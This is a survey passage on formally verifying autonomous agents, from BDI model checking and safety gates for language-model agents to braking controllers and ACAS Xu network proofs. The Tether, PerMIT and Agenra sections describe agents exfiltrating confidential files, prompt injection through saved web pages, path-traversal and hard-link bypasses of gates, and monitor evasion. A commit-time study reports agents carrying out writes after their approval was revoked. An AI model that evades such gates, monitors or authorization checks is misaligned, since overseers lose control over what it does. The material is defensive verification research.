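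A third approach is to simplify the agent. In *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2018), Izzo, Qu and Veres treat goals as a kind of belief and let the agent respond to all new events at once, instead of choosing one per cycle. A model of the agent then has fewer states because it doesn't need to track which events are waiting. Their software translates the agent into a probabilistic model for PRISM, but the designer has to supply the probability of each perception.

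### Impossible perceptions and missing ones

Random perceptions include combinations that seem impossible. In the cruise-control example, AJPF explored cases in which the driver brakes and accelerates at the same time. Dennis and colleagues argue that a faulty sensor could report this. The extra combinations don't weaken the proof of a safety property, but they take time to check and can produce counterexamples that would never happen in practice.

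Liveness properties are harder, because a world that can do anything may never cooperate. A satellite can't reach its position if it never receives a plan for getting there. Dennis and colleagues therefore write the necessary assumptions into the theorem. One of them is:

G(A(request plan) → F B(have plan))

The theorem then has the form "if these assumptions hold, the agent eventually believes it is in position". Readers can see what the theorem depends on without reading the test environment's code. The theorem doesn't cover runs in which planning fails.

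Leaving out a possible perception is more dangerous than including an impossible one, because the proof can then miss a real failure. Dennis and colleagues chose the possible perceptions by hand, although they hope to automate this step. They also assumed that the satellite agent reasons instantly, so its perceptions change only when it acts. The proof would therefore not cover a fault reported while the agent was still choosing a plan.

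### Situations that the rules don't cover

People have to write a BDI agent's plans in advance, and the rules it should follow may be long and vague. According to *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), the Rules of the Air contain about 15,000 words, some passages can be interpreted in several ways, and formalising all the rules would be impractical. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes checking an agent against some of the rules as "necessary, though not sufficient" for broader confidence in it. Webster and colleagues' airmanship properties fill some of the gaps. One requires the agent to keep checking for messages from air traffic control.

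Beliefs can also have gaps. If the search robot can't represent a gas leak, it can enter a building full of gas without ever choosing something it believes to be unsafe. Neither a proof about its choices nor a longer run of the model checker can reveal the danger.

In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) acknowledges that writing explicit rules takes extra work and that some problems are hard to express as rules. He recommends using explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems and neural networks for tasks that suit them better, such as recognising objects. The rest of the system can then include safeguards against the networks' mistakes.

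Plans can also stop working after deployment, for instance when a rover's wheels wear out. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) propose an agent that compares each action's result with the expected one. If an action failed repeatedly, the agent would look for a replacement among its other actions or learn a new description of what the action does. An automated planner would then patch the affected plans, and AJPF would check the new version before the agent used it. These repeated checks could take a long time. Stringer and colleagues also warn that the approach may not suit systems such as drones, for which learning from failure is dangerous and a controlled stop would be safer.

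## What can be proved when a language model proposes the actions?

Unlike a BDI agent, a language model has no readable plans for a model checker to explore. Its replies come from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can yet prove that it will never propose a particular action. Proofs about language-model agents therefore usually leave the model unverified and cover the software that turns its proposals into actions.

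Like Sterling's theorem, these proofs rely on the arbitrary-proposer assumption. Moon and Varshney express it in Dafny by declaring the language model as a method that returns a value of type Action but has no body. Because there is no code to analyze, Dafny has to allow for every value of that type. A successful proof therefore also covers models that an attacker controls and more capable models that don't exist yet, as long as other software converts their output into an Action.

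### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney's theorem concerns two labelled transition systems that share a set of actions. The abstract model M describes permitted behavior simply enough that safety is easy to prove. The concrete model C describes what the agent software does, step by step. Both are total, meaning every action in every state leads to at least one event and next state, even if the event is a refusal.

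Each model has a policy, which is a condition on whole steps. Write Π_M(m, a, d, m′) if M's policy permits action a to produce event d and change the state from m to m′, and Π_C(c, a, e, c′) for the same condition on C. Two relations connect the models: R pairs states of M with states of C, and Q pairs their events. C refines M if three conditions hold:

- Initial states: R pairs the initial state of M with the initial state of C.
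- Step simulation: if R pairs m with c, and action a can take C from c to c′ with event e, then a can also take M from m to some m′ with some event d, such that R pairs m′ with c′ and Q pairs d with e.
- Safety preservation: for every such pair of matching steps, if Π_M(m, a, d, m′) holds, then Π_C(c, a, e, c′) holds.

The theorem has two premises:

- Abstract safety: every step of every run of M satisfies Π_M, whatever sequence of actions the AI proposes.
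- Refinement: C refines M.

The conclusion is that every step of every run of C satisfies Π_C.

To prove it, we build a matching run of M for any given run of C. The condition on initial states gives the starting point. Whenever the two runs are in paired states, step simulation gives M a next step that uses the same action and leads to paired states again. By induction, M has a complete run with exactly the actions that the language model proposed. Abstract safety covers every sequence of actions, so each step of this run satisfies Π_M. By safety preservation, the corresponding step of C satisfies Π_C.

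In the budget example, M could store the total spent, t, in dollars, while C stores the amount remaining, r, in cents. R pairs t with r if r = 100 × (100,000 − t), and Q pairs "pay x dollars" with "transfer 100x cents". Initially t is 0 and r is 10,000,000, so the initial states match. C makes a transfer only if 100x ≤ r, which is equivalent to t + x ≤ 100,000, so M can make the matching payment.

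Suppose a programmer subtracts x from r instead of 100x. After a $45,000 purchase, r is 9,955,000, which R pairs with a total of $450. M can't go from $0 to $450 by approving a $45,000 purchase, so step simulation fails and Dafny rejects the proof. An invariant about r alone, such as "r is never negative", would not have revealed this bug, because it would still hold.

The theorem implies that if every externally visible effect of the deployed system is represented by an event in C, then every such effect satisfies Π_C. This condition is a form of effect exclusivity and remains an assumption about the deployed system.

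### The rules for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to the PocketFlow framework, which has only about 100 lines of code. A developer describes an agent as a graph. Each node does one job and emits an action, and the framework follows the edge with that action's label to the next node. The verified version accepts four kinds of action, and its policy restricts three kinds of event:

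- The agent may read a file only if its path is under a chosen workspace folder.
- The agent may call a tool only if the tool is on a list of allowed tools.
- The agent may take another step only if it has not exceeded a fixed limit.

The software records only permitted events, so three invariants hold in every reachable state: all recorded paths begin with the workspace folder, all recorded tools are on the list, and the step counter is within the limit. The refinement proof needs further conditions, for example that the length of the history matches the step counter.

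A pipeline of language models wrote the specification and proof, and Dafny checked each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. When Moon and Varshney ran this code on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

The rules are weaker than they may sound. The printed theorem requires each path to start with the workspace folder. If this is a text comparison, "/workspace/../secrets.txt" also passes, although it normally refers to a file outside the workspace. Some other component would have to resolve the path first. The tool rule checks which tool the agent calls but not the arguments, so an agent with permission to use an email tool could send any message to anyone.

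### Narrow actions and general commands

If the developer adds a tool that runs any shell command, the agent can delete the user's files or upload them all to a stranger's server. The theorem still holds, because each of these actions is a permitted call to a permitted tool. Moon and Varshney conclude that a general shell reduces the guarantee to whatever the shell itself guarantees.

With a narrow action type, the arguments largely determine the effect. A gate can compare the amount in "pay this vendor $45,000" with the budget. If the type has no action for deleting files, the agent can't request a deletion, so the gate needs no rule against it. To check a shell command in advance, the gate would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, and no algorithm can do that in every case. However, a narrow interface also prevents useful actions that the developer didn't foresee, and each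 additional kind of action adds cases to the proof.

Gates on individual tool calls don't necessarily make agents less useful. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate that blocks an agent from writing data until verification succeeds, but gave no formal proof of it. None of 467 write calls went through too early, compared with 4.3% without the gate. The agent completed 49.0% of tasks with the gate and 46.2% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another version controlled which tools the agent could use in each phase. With that version, 4.4% of writes were premature and the agent completed only 20.0% of tasks, so the benefit came from checking the write itself.

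### Checking what a shell command does

Coding agents need a general shell for much of their work. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that runs each command in isolation and observes its effects before keeping or discarding them.

In their example, a company wants an agent to upload a status report to GitHub but never its confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the gate should allow only the first. Tether handles each command as follows:

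1. It runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system, so changes don't reach the real files. A local proxy holds any outgoing network request.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload".
3. A gate written in Lean checks each abstract action against the policy.
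4. If the policy permits the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

The gate's state includes a label σ(f) for each file f and a label T for the most confidential information that the agent has seen. The levels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in rising order. Ignoring labels for folders, the main updates are:

- Reading f raises T to at least σ(f).
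- Writing to f raises σ(f) to at least T.
- Copying f to g gives g the label of f, and leaves T unchanged.

Copying the inventory over the report makes the report Sensitive, so a rule that allows only Public uploads blocks the report's upload. The rule still blocks the upload if the agent first copies the inventory through ten temporary files.

None of the 11 actions lowers T. A fuller sample policy in the paper also requires T to be Public before the agent can upload anything to an outside host. Under that policy, once an agent has displayed the inventory, it can't upload even a harmless report. Sistla and colleagues note that they could add an action that lowers labels, but their policy didn't need one.

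Their main theorem covers a policy with 24 rules. For every initial state and every finite sequence of actions that the policy allows, seven invariants hold. Three of them are:

- If the agent starts without Secret data, it never sees any.
- Secret data reaches only local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's own services.
- Once the agent has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data, it can't raise its privileges.

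The theorem defines data reaching a host without referring to the current labels, so it also shows that the labels continue to track confidential data as it moves between files. A theorem that the gate uploads only files labelled Public would have done little more than restate the rule. A language model wrote the proofs, which use induction on the sequence of actions, and Lean checked them.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that asks a language model to judge each command. They also tested Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions:

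| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts, whose behavior isn't visible from the command. Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground and was of a kind Tether models. This excludes most work with databases and background processes. The team had also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on new tasks.

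Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for. Another 17 involved commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. System calls don't show whether the agent used the contents, so Tether treats the agent as having read them.

The team also had a language model attack the system. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed bugs in how Tether interpreted system calls. For example, Tether had failed to track hard links, which give one file several names. These bugs didn't contradict the theorem, which takes the abstract actions as given.

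Tether tracks the confidential data an agent has seen, while *PerMIT* (2026) restricts what can influence the agent. It separates the agent's long-term memory into endorsed and untrusted stores, and shows the protected language model only the endorsed store. The model can refer to untrusted items only through placeholders. The paper proves in Lean that two runs that differ only in untrusted memory give the model the same observations. The proof allows the model to be any function of its observations and random choices, so its responses are also the same in both runs. An instruction hidden in a saved web page therefore can't change the model's decisions unless someone endorses the page.

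### Permissions that earlier actions use up

Some permissions allow only a certain number of uses. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, show that widening such a permission can block a workflow that used to succeed. In their example, an agent should be able to delete A and B once each. For each deletion, the gate uses up the first permission on the list that fits:

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
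|---|---|---|
| One deletion of B; one deletion of A | allowed | second deletion refused |
| One deletion of A or B; one deletion of A | second deletion refused | allowed |

Under the wider permissions, deleting A uses up the only permission that also covers B. The change breaks a legitimate workflow and allows a forbidden one.

Agenra therefore treats safety and preservation as separate properties. A change to the permissions preserves existing workflows if every sequence of calls that was possible before remains possible, assuming that outside services respond in the same way. The proof uses a relation between the old and new usage counters, with two requirements:

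- The relation pairs the initial counters.
- Whenever it pairs two sets of counters and the old permissions can cover a call, the new permissions can cover it too, and the relation also pairs the updated counters.

By induction, the new permissions preserve every old workflow, whatever its length. The argument is like step simulation in the containment theorem, but it runs in the opposite direction, since refinement shows that an implementation does nothing outside its model. No suitable relation exists in the table's example, because after the agent deletes A, the old permissions can still cover B and the new ones can't.

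Raising a limit on uses, adding a permission at the end of the list, and reordering independent permissions always preserve workflows, so Agenra only has to recognise the form of the change. For other changes to finite limits, Lean checks a proposed relation. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test revisions. The system certified all 21 that preserved their workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. It also certified a real change that doubled an agent's message limit in an open-source application.

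A change can preserve every workflow and still be unsafe. In another example, an agent has to remove the private fields from a report and email the result to Alice once. Raising the limit from one email to two preserves every workflow, but it lets the agent send the report twice. The gate, which consists of functions verified in Lean, counts each attempt before the email tool runs, so a failed attempt also uses up the permission. This prevents duplicates when nobody knows whether the first email arrived.

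The same example shows how a correct gate can enforce an incomplete rule. One version of the policy required the email's text to come from the tool that removes private fields, but didn't restrict what went into that tool. An attacker's text could pass through the tool and use up the only permitted email. An extra rule on the tool's input blocked this attack and still allowed all six legitimate orders of calls.

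### Approvals that lapse before execution

An agent may receive approval for an action and carry it out minutes later, when the approval is no longer valid. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the effect the agent produced. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, for example when someone rewrote an approved script.

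Santos-Grueiro's solution is commit-time authorization, which checks approval at the moment an effect becomes permanent. The check requires at least one complete justification, with up to five parts:

- a grant that covers this exact effect and that nobody has withdrawn
- the facts the approval relied on, such as the version of a document, which must still be true
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
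- evidence that the request matches the effect in the grant
- permission to use this route, for instance because nobody has cancelled this branch of the work

The gate must check that all the parts are valid in the same justification, because parts that are each valid in a different justification may not authorize the change together. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8 and receives approval 4, which its owner later revokes. Approval 3 is still live. A gate that looks separately for a live approval and a current version could combine approval 3 with the version number from approval 4, and allow a change to version 8 that no live approval covers.

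Proofs in Lean show that the gate selects only complete, valid justifications, and that every effect in a run has such a justification, as long as the service checks the justification and applies the effect in one indivisible step. If one service handles approvals and another holds the data, the approval service issues a temporary, single-use reservation for the exact effect. The data service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. Santos-Grueiro proves that this transfer can authorize only the intended effect, and only once. The proofs assume that the services providing the evidence are honest and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

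Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would follow the rule without a gate. Five language models were told the rule in their instructions, but when nothing notified them of a change, they mostly completed their tasks with unauthorized effects, even when they could have looked up the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorized effects by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer of those by Qwen and Gemma.

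In a further test, agents on the coding platform OpenHands fixed bugs and tried to publish the result to a production system after losing permission to do so. A service that checked only the resource's version applied all 12 revoked writes, while a service with the commit-time check applied none. In 11 of 12 cases in which the agents received no notice, they then published to a test system that had its own approval. The gate took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct authorization check.

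### A certificate for each action

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a design in which each action must produce a proof object that Lean can check. Every kind of action has a precondition on the state before it and a postcondition that relates the states before and after. The language model proposes an action and its arguments. The software then checks the precondition, carries out the action, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate that both held.

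For a purchase of x dollars, the precondition could be that the old total plus x is at most $100,000, and the postcondition that the new total equals the old total plus x. Together they imply that the new total is within budget. A certificate for a whole run is a list of certificates, one per action, with a proof that each action starts in the state where the previous one ended. Lean rejects the list at the first action that lacks a valid certificate, or if the states don't match, for example because a bank charged a fee between two purchases.

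When an action such as a payment can't be undone, only the precondition can prevent a bad one, because the system checks it before acting. The system checks the postcondition afterward, when a failure can still stop the next action and alert someone.

The paper also gives a simplified definition of a certificate in Lean, in which the certificate contains its own precondition and postcondition. The definition doesn't require these to match the official ones for the action. A certificate with "true" for both could pass Lean's check, so whoever accepts a certificate must also confirm that it uses the right conditions.

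### Proving that new permissions stay within a limit

The proofs so far cover a gate's code or a particular policy, but permissions can change while an agent is working. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in a sandbox whose policy controls, among other things, which network requests they can make. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, an agent can read a log of its recently refused requests, propose a new rule and wait for a developer to approve or reject it. A developer who reviews many such proposals may miss a rule that grants too much.

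Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, proposes using a solver for this kind of review and introduces it with a containment query. For a proposed policy and a policy that sets the maximum, such a query has this form:

Is there a request x such that proposed(x) and not maximum(x)?

Suppose the maximum policy lets an agent read anything in a GitHub repository and create issues there. To create an issue, the agent asks for permission to send POST requests to any address in the repository. The solver returns "sat" and shows the developer an example of what the rule would add, such as a POST request that publishes a new release. If the agent narrows its proposal to POST requests that create issues, the solver returns "unsat". Because the query covers all possible requests, this proves that nothing the proposal allows exceeds the maximum, whichever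 requests the agent later makes.

The result depends on what the formulas represent. Suppose a policy allows only read requests to GitHub's web interface, but the sandbox also lets the version-control program git connect with a password that permits changes. Git can still upload code because it uses a different protocol, and a query that describes only web requests would miss this. The formulas therefore also have to describe the programs in the sandbox, their protocols and what each password permits.

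Watson cites earlier work at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that used proofs to check access policies for its cloud computing and storage services. AWS also offers a tool that compares policies in Cedar, an open language for access rules. The tool can report that an old and a new set of policies allow exactly the same requests, or that the new set allows everything the old one did and more. It raises no false alarms, because every violation it reports is demonstrated by at least one real request.

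*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that OpenShell is adopting Cedar partly because comparing Cedar policies is decidable, so an algorithm can always reach an answer instead of returning "unknown". *Securing the agentic era* (Google, 2026) announced a similar policy-comparison tool, built on Z3, for Google's Common Expression Language. The tool can prove that a policy rewritten by an AI agent is equivalent to the original, including on inputs that no test covers.

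These comparisons consider one request at a time, which is enough if the gate's decision never depends on earlier requests. It isn't enough for permissions that run out. In Agenra's deletion example, the wider permissions allow each individual deletion that the old ones allowed, so comparing requests individually would show no loss, but the agent can no longer delete A and then B. Raman presents policies that depend on the order of events as a future step for OpenShell.

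## What can be proved about actions in the physical world?

A payment gate can protect a budget by blocking payments, but a car keeps moving while its gate checks a command and after the gate rejects that command. The gate therefore has to act while a safe option still exists.

Position and speed pass through infinitely many values between two decisions, so a model checker can't list every state, and a condition that holds at each decision could fail in between. Invariants still work, but the proof has to show that both the program's steps and the physical motion preserve them.

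### A car that must stop before an obstacle

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, use the example of a car on a straight road with a fixed obstacle ahead. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machines.) Let p be the car's position, v its speed and o the obstacle's position. The model repeats these steps any number of times:

1. The controller chooses an acceleration a, which is either A (accelerate) or −B (brake).
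2. The environment chooses a disturbance d, between dmin and dmax, which makes the car respond more or less strongly than the controller intended.
3. The car moves for at most T seconds according to p′ = v and v′ = a + d, where the prime means "rate of change". It can't roll backwards.

The safety property is that p < o in every reachable state.

Suppose A is 2 m/s², B is 6 m/s², the disturbance is at most 1 m/s² in either direction, and T is one second. In the worst case the car then accelerates at 3 m/s² and brakes at only 5 m/s². Write b for this weakest braking, B − dmax. A car with speed v needs v/b seconds to stop, and its average speed while stopping is v/2, so it travels v²/2b. At 20 m/s, that is 40 metres. The car can therefore still stop in time if

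o − p > v²/2b.

This condition isn't enough to permit acceleration. Suppose the obstacle is 60 metres away and the car accelerates for one second. In the worst case it travels 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. It now needs 52.9 metres to stop but has only 38.5, so even if it brakes from then on, it may hit the obstacle at 12 m/s.

The gate has to add the distance the car covers before the next decision to the stopping distance at its new speed. It may permit acceleration only if

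o − p > vT + (A + dmax)T²/2 + (v + (A + dmax)T)²/2b.

At 20 m/s, the right-hand side is 21.5 + 52.9 = 74.4 metres. The obstacle is 80 metres away, so the car may accelerate. One second later it has at least 58.5 metres left and needs at most 52.9 metres to stop. In the worst case the gate must then make it brake, and it stops with 5.6 metres to spare.

The required gap depends heavily on how long the car may have to wait for the next decision:

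| Longest time between decisions | Gap needed to accelerate at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 43.2 m |
| 1 s | 74.4 m |
| 5 s | 260 m |

The car can be less cautious than this even with a slow AI model, because T is the time between the gate's decisions. A gate that runs ten times a second can brake by default whenever the model hasn't produced an output yet.

### Why the condition is an invariant

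The invariant is the first condition, o − p > v²/2b. It must hold when the car starts, and it rules out a collision because v²/2b is never negative, so the gap o − p is always greater than zero. The proof that the invariant continues to hold has two cases.

- Braking: let m be the margin, (o − p) − v²/2b. Its rate of change is −v − v·v′/b, which equals v(−v′/b − 1). While the car brakes, v′ is at most −b, so −v′/b is at least 1 and the margin never shrinks.
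- Accelerating: the car travels farthest and ends up fastest if the interval lasts the full T seconds and the disturbance is dmax. The gate's test ensures that the margin is positive even then. Any shorter interval or weaker disturbance leaves a larger margin, so the condition holds at every moment in between.

Proving the braking case requires only the sign of a rate of change, not a solution to the equations of motion. This helps with more complicated machines, whose equations often have no exact solution that can be written down. Fulton and Platzer prove such statements in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computation and motion. People have to guide its search for a proof.

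Braking preserves the invariant in every state that satisfies it, so the gate can always substitute braking for a command it refuses. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its gate would need a different fallback, such as a turn the aircraft can safely continue for as long as necessary.

Treating the obstacle as fixed is an important simplification. If a cyclist rides into the stationary car, p < o becomes false although the car did all it could. A specification for moving obstacles could instead require the car to have stopped before any contact, but this would also permit the car to stop in the path of a truck.

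### Putting a learned controller behind the proof

A reinforcement learning program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. While learning, it may try dangerous actions because it doesn't know their results. Fulton and Platzer's method, Justified Speculative Control, lets the learner choose only among actions that pass the test from the proof. For example, at 20 m/s the learner may accelerate or brake if the obstacle is 80 metres away, but may only brake if it is 60 metres away.

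Their theorem states that if the equations of motion are accurate, the learner never reaches a state that violates the safety property during or after training. As with other gates, the proof doesn't depend on what the learner has learned. KeYmaera X derives the test from the safety theorem and proves that the two correspond, which avoids errors a programmer might make when translating the inequality into code.

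Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as random, but the filter accounts for every disturbance within the limits, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue that even a disturbance with a 5% probability may well happen during a long drive. If it had an independent 5% chance of happening each second, it would have a 95% chance of happening at least once within a minute.

This caution rules out some actions that are usually safe. With a gap of 70 metres, accelerating for one second would usually cause no trouble, because the disturbance is rarely at its worst. The filter blocks that action, so the learner can't learn this from experience. A more accurate bound on the disturbance would help more than further training.

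The idea of guarding an untrusted controller with a trusted one predates this method. In the Simplex architecture, a verified baseline controller takes over from a more capable one when the machine is about to leave its safe range. Shielding similarly monitors or corrects a learner's actions to enforce rules written in temporal logic. *Neural Simplex* extended the Simplex architecture to neural controllers, according to *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which compares these designs. In all of them, the safeguard has to act early enough. For the car at 20 m/s, a baseline controller that waits until the gap is 39 metres takes over too late.

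### Testing the model against the real motion

The theorem assumes that the equations are accurate, but a road can be icier than the model allows. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) notes that perfect models of a robot and its environment, which many synthesis methods assume, don't exist in practice. A program can at least check whether the latest motion fits the model. KeYmaera X's ModelPlex method derives two tests for this purpose:

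- The controller monitor checks whether the model permits the chosen command in the current state. This is the test that filters the learner's actions.
- The model monitor compares the state before and after each interval, and checks whether the equations could have produced the change.

Suppose the car brakes for one second from 20 m/s. With a disturbance of at most 1 m/s², its new speed must be between 13 and 15 m/s, and it must have travelled between 16.5 and 17.5 metres. If it is still going at 18 m/s, no permitted disturbance could have caused this, and the model monitor returns "false".

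The measured speed and distance also have to agree. A final speed of 14 m/s implies a distance of exactly 17 metres, because the model keeps the disturbance constant during each interval. Fulton and Platzer's monitor tests for exact equality, so a ten-centimetre error in the position sensor would trigger it. A practical monitor needs some tolerance, and the safety proof then needs a larger margin to allow for sensor errors.

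If both monitors have returned "true" at every step, the run so far fits the model and the invariant has held, but the next stretch of road may not fit the model. Suppose the obstacle is 45 metres away and the car brakes from 20 m/s on ice, where it slows at only 2 m/s². The model monitor detects the mismatch after one second, when the car has 26 metres left and needs 81 to stop. Even with the brakes fully on, the car will hit the obstacle at almost 15 m/s.

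A "false" result means only that the proof no longer applies. The car may even be safer than expected. For example, the monitor would also return "false" if unusually good tyres slowed the car from 20 to 12 m/s in one second.

After a "false" result, the basic version of Justified Speculative Control removes the filter and lets the learner choose any action, including accelerating towards the obstacle. It does this because a filter based on a wrong model may forbid the action that would help. A refined version rewards the learner for bringing the observed motion closer to the model's predictions. In experiments, this quickly brought the learner back into states that the model covered. However, Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that the safety guarantee holds only if the deviations stay within known bounds. For a real car, full braking seems a better default than free choice, although the proof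 doesn't support that either.

Another method starts with several models and discards those that the observations contradict. It permits an action only if every remaining model does. Suppose one model describes a dry road, on which the brakes provide 6 m/s², and another describes a wet road, on which they provide 4 m/s². At 20 m/s with a gap of 80 metres, the dry-road model permits acceleration but the wet-road model doesn't, so the car brakes. The wet-road model predicts a speed between 15 and 17 m/s after one second. If the speed is 14 m/s instead, the method discards that model and uses only the dry-road model from then on.

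The method can protect the car only if its set of models includes an accurate one. The models can also leave the car with no permitted action. At 20 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, stopping on a wet road could take 66.7 metres, so the wet-road condition already fails and that model's monitor rejects even braking.

### ACAS Xu and proofs about a network's outputs

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a neural network itself, rather than guarding it with a filter. They have often used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a test case. Its original design chose manoeuvres from lookup tables that took up several gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that researchers proposed replacing the tables with a set of small neural networks to save memory.

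The benchmark contains 45 networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026). The inputs describe the relative position, direction and speed of the two aircraft. The outputs are scores for five recommendations: "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed), weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn. The network recommends the option with the lowest score.

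A typical property specifies a range X of inputs for which the network must not recommend "clear of conflict":

For every x in X, some other option has a lower score than "clear of conflict".

X might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver called Reluplex to prove a property like this for most of the 45 networks.

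Testing can't prove that a property holds for every input in a set X, because X contains infinitely many points. A solver can instead use the fact that each neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. For any fixed choice of which neurons do which, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so solvers calculate bounds that rule out many combinations at once, and split a case further only when the bounds are too loose.

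When a property doesn't hold for every input, it may help to know how often it fails. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks* calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a random input violates a property. For ACAS Xu, it found tighter bounds than an earlier tool, ProbStar, in a similar time, while a branch-and-bound method timed out on every case. The probability depends on the assumed distribution of inputs, which may differ from that of real aircraft encounters.

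Another approach is to keep part of the original table. In a design called a safety net, a program first checks whether the current situation falls within one of the stored boxes. If so, it returns the table's recommendation, and otherwise it uses the network. In an earlier study of horizontal manoeuvres, the stored entries took up less memory than the network. The safety net makes the system agree with the table in the stored cases, but doesn't show that the table's advice is safe.

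None of these results proves that the aircraft stay apart. A network could recommend a strong left turn, then a strong right turn one second later, and keep alternating. It would satisfy the property because it never recommends "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would fly roughly straight ahead into the other one. To rule this out, a proof has to include how each aircraft moves and how quickly it responds.

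### From output bounds to safe motion

A property of the outputs is enough if it comes from a proof about the motion. For the car, the right property is:

For every state with o − p > v²/2b, if the network chooses "accelerate", then the acceleration test holds.

A method called VerSAILLE starts with a set of control choices that someone has proved safe in KeYmaera X, and derives a specification that a network verifier can check. Any network that satisfies this specification is safe for an unlimited time, because every choice it makes preserves the invariant. It also doesn't need a filter, since the filter would never refuse its commands. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, reports that VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated the method on airborne collision avoidance.

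A proof based on an invariant requires someone to find the invariant first, which may be too difficult for a complicated machine. Other tools start with a set of possible states and calculate, one step at a time, where the network and the laws of motion together could take the machine. *Vancomycert* points out that the approximation errors accumulate, so these tools can cover only a finite period.

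Part of the error comes from ignoring how quantities are related. If a car's speed is between 19 and 21 m/s and a command subtracts exactly that speed, the result is always zero. A tool that stores only the two ranges must allow for both 19 − 21 and 21 − 19, so it computes a range of −2 to 2 m/s. The next step starts from this wider range, and the estimates soon become too broad to prove anything.

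Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, address this by putting the network and the machine's motion into a single calculation that covers every step. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, works roughly as follows:

1. It encloses each curved function in the equations of motion between two flat surfaces, one above and one below. It does the same for the neurons.
2. It combines these bounds across all the time steps, which preserves the relations between quantities.
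3. If the bounds prove the property, it stops.
4. Otherwise it splits the problem, either by dividing the range of a variable such as speed or by fixing whether a neuron is active. It then tries again on each part.

The property is proved if every part passes and refuted if any part yields a real violation. Graphics processors can check many parts at once. Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but they describe the general problem as unsolved and write that the best existing solvers can't yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of practical autonomous systems.

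Their definition of safety covers a fixed number of time steps and requires the machine to avoid unsafe states at each one. In the model, a car that moves two metres per step could therefore jump over a one-metre obstacle and still count as safe. Engineers can prevent this by enlarging the unsafe region to cover the distance between steps. They can also extend the proof indefinitely if every state the machine can reach after the last step lies within the original set of starting states, because the same proof then applies to each following period.

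*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a problem that no single tool could handle in full. A gliding drone can stay in the air for an arbitrary length of time, depending on the airflow, and its model has six continuously changing variables. According to the paper, the reachability tool CORA doesn't support unlimited time, and the network verifier Marabou doesn't support differential equations. The motion was also too complex for tools that can handle unlimited time, such as KeYmaera X. The study therefore split the goal into two simpler tasks. The first concerned the network without the full motion, and the second was to check whether the drone, from a given range of starting positions, always reaches a region around its target path within a fixed time. Even together, the two results wouldn't prove the original goal.

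All these networks have far fewer inputs than one that processes camera images. ACAS Xu has five, whereas a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. Proofs about vehicles usually avoid image inputs by taking the obstacle's position as given.

### Robots that language models program or control

Language models can also write a robot's control software, which is easier to verify than a neural network because it has explicit rules. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) puts controllers through a cycle of AI generation and formal verification. Its three case studies are small: about 220 lines of Java for a ground robot with three operating modes, 613 for a safety governor with four modes, and 618 for a robot that searches for the source of a chemical.

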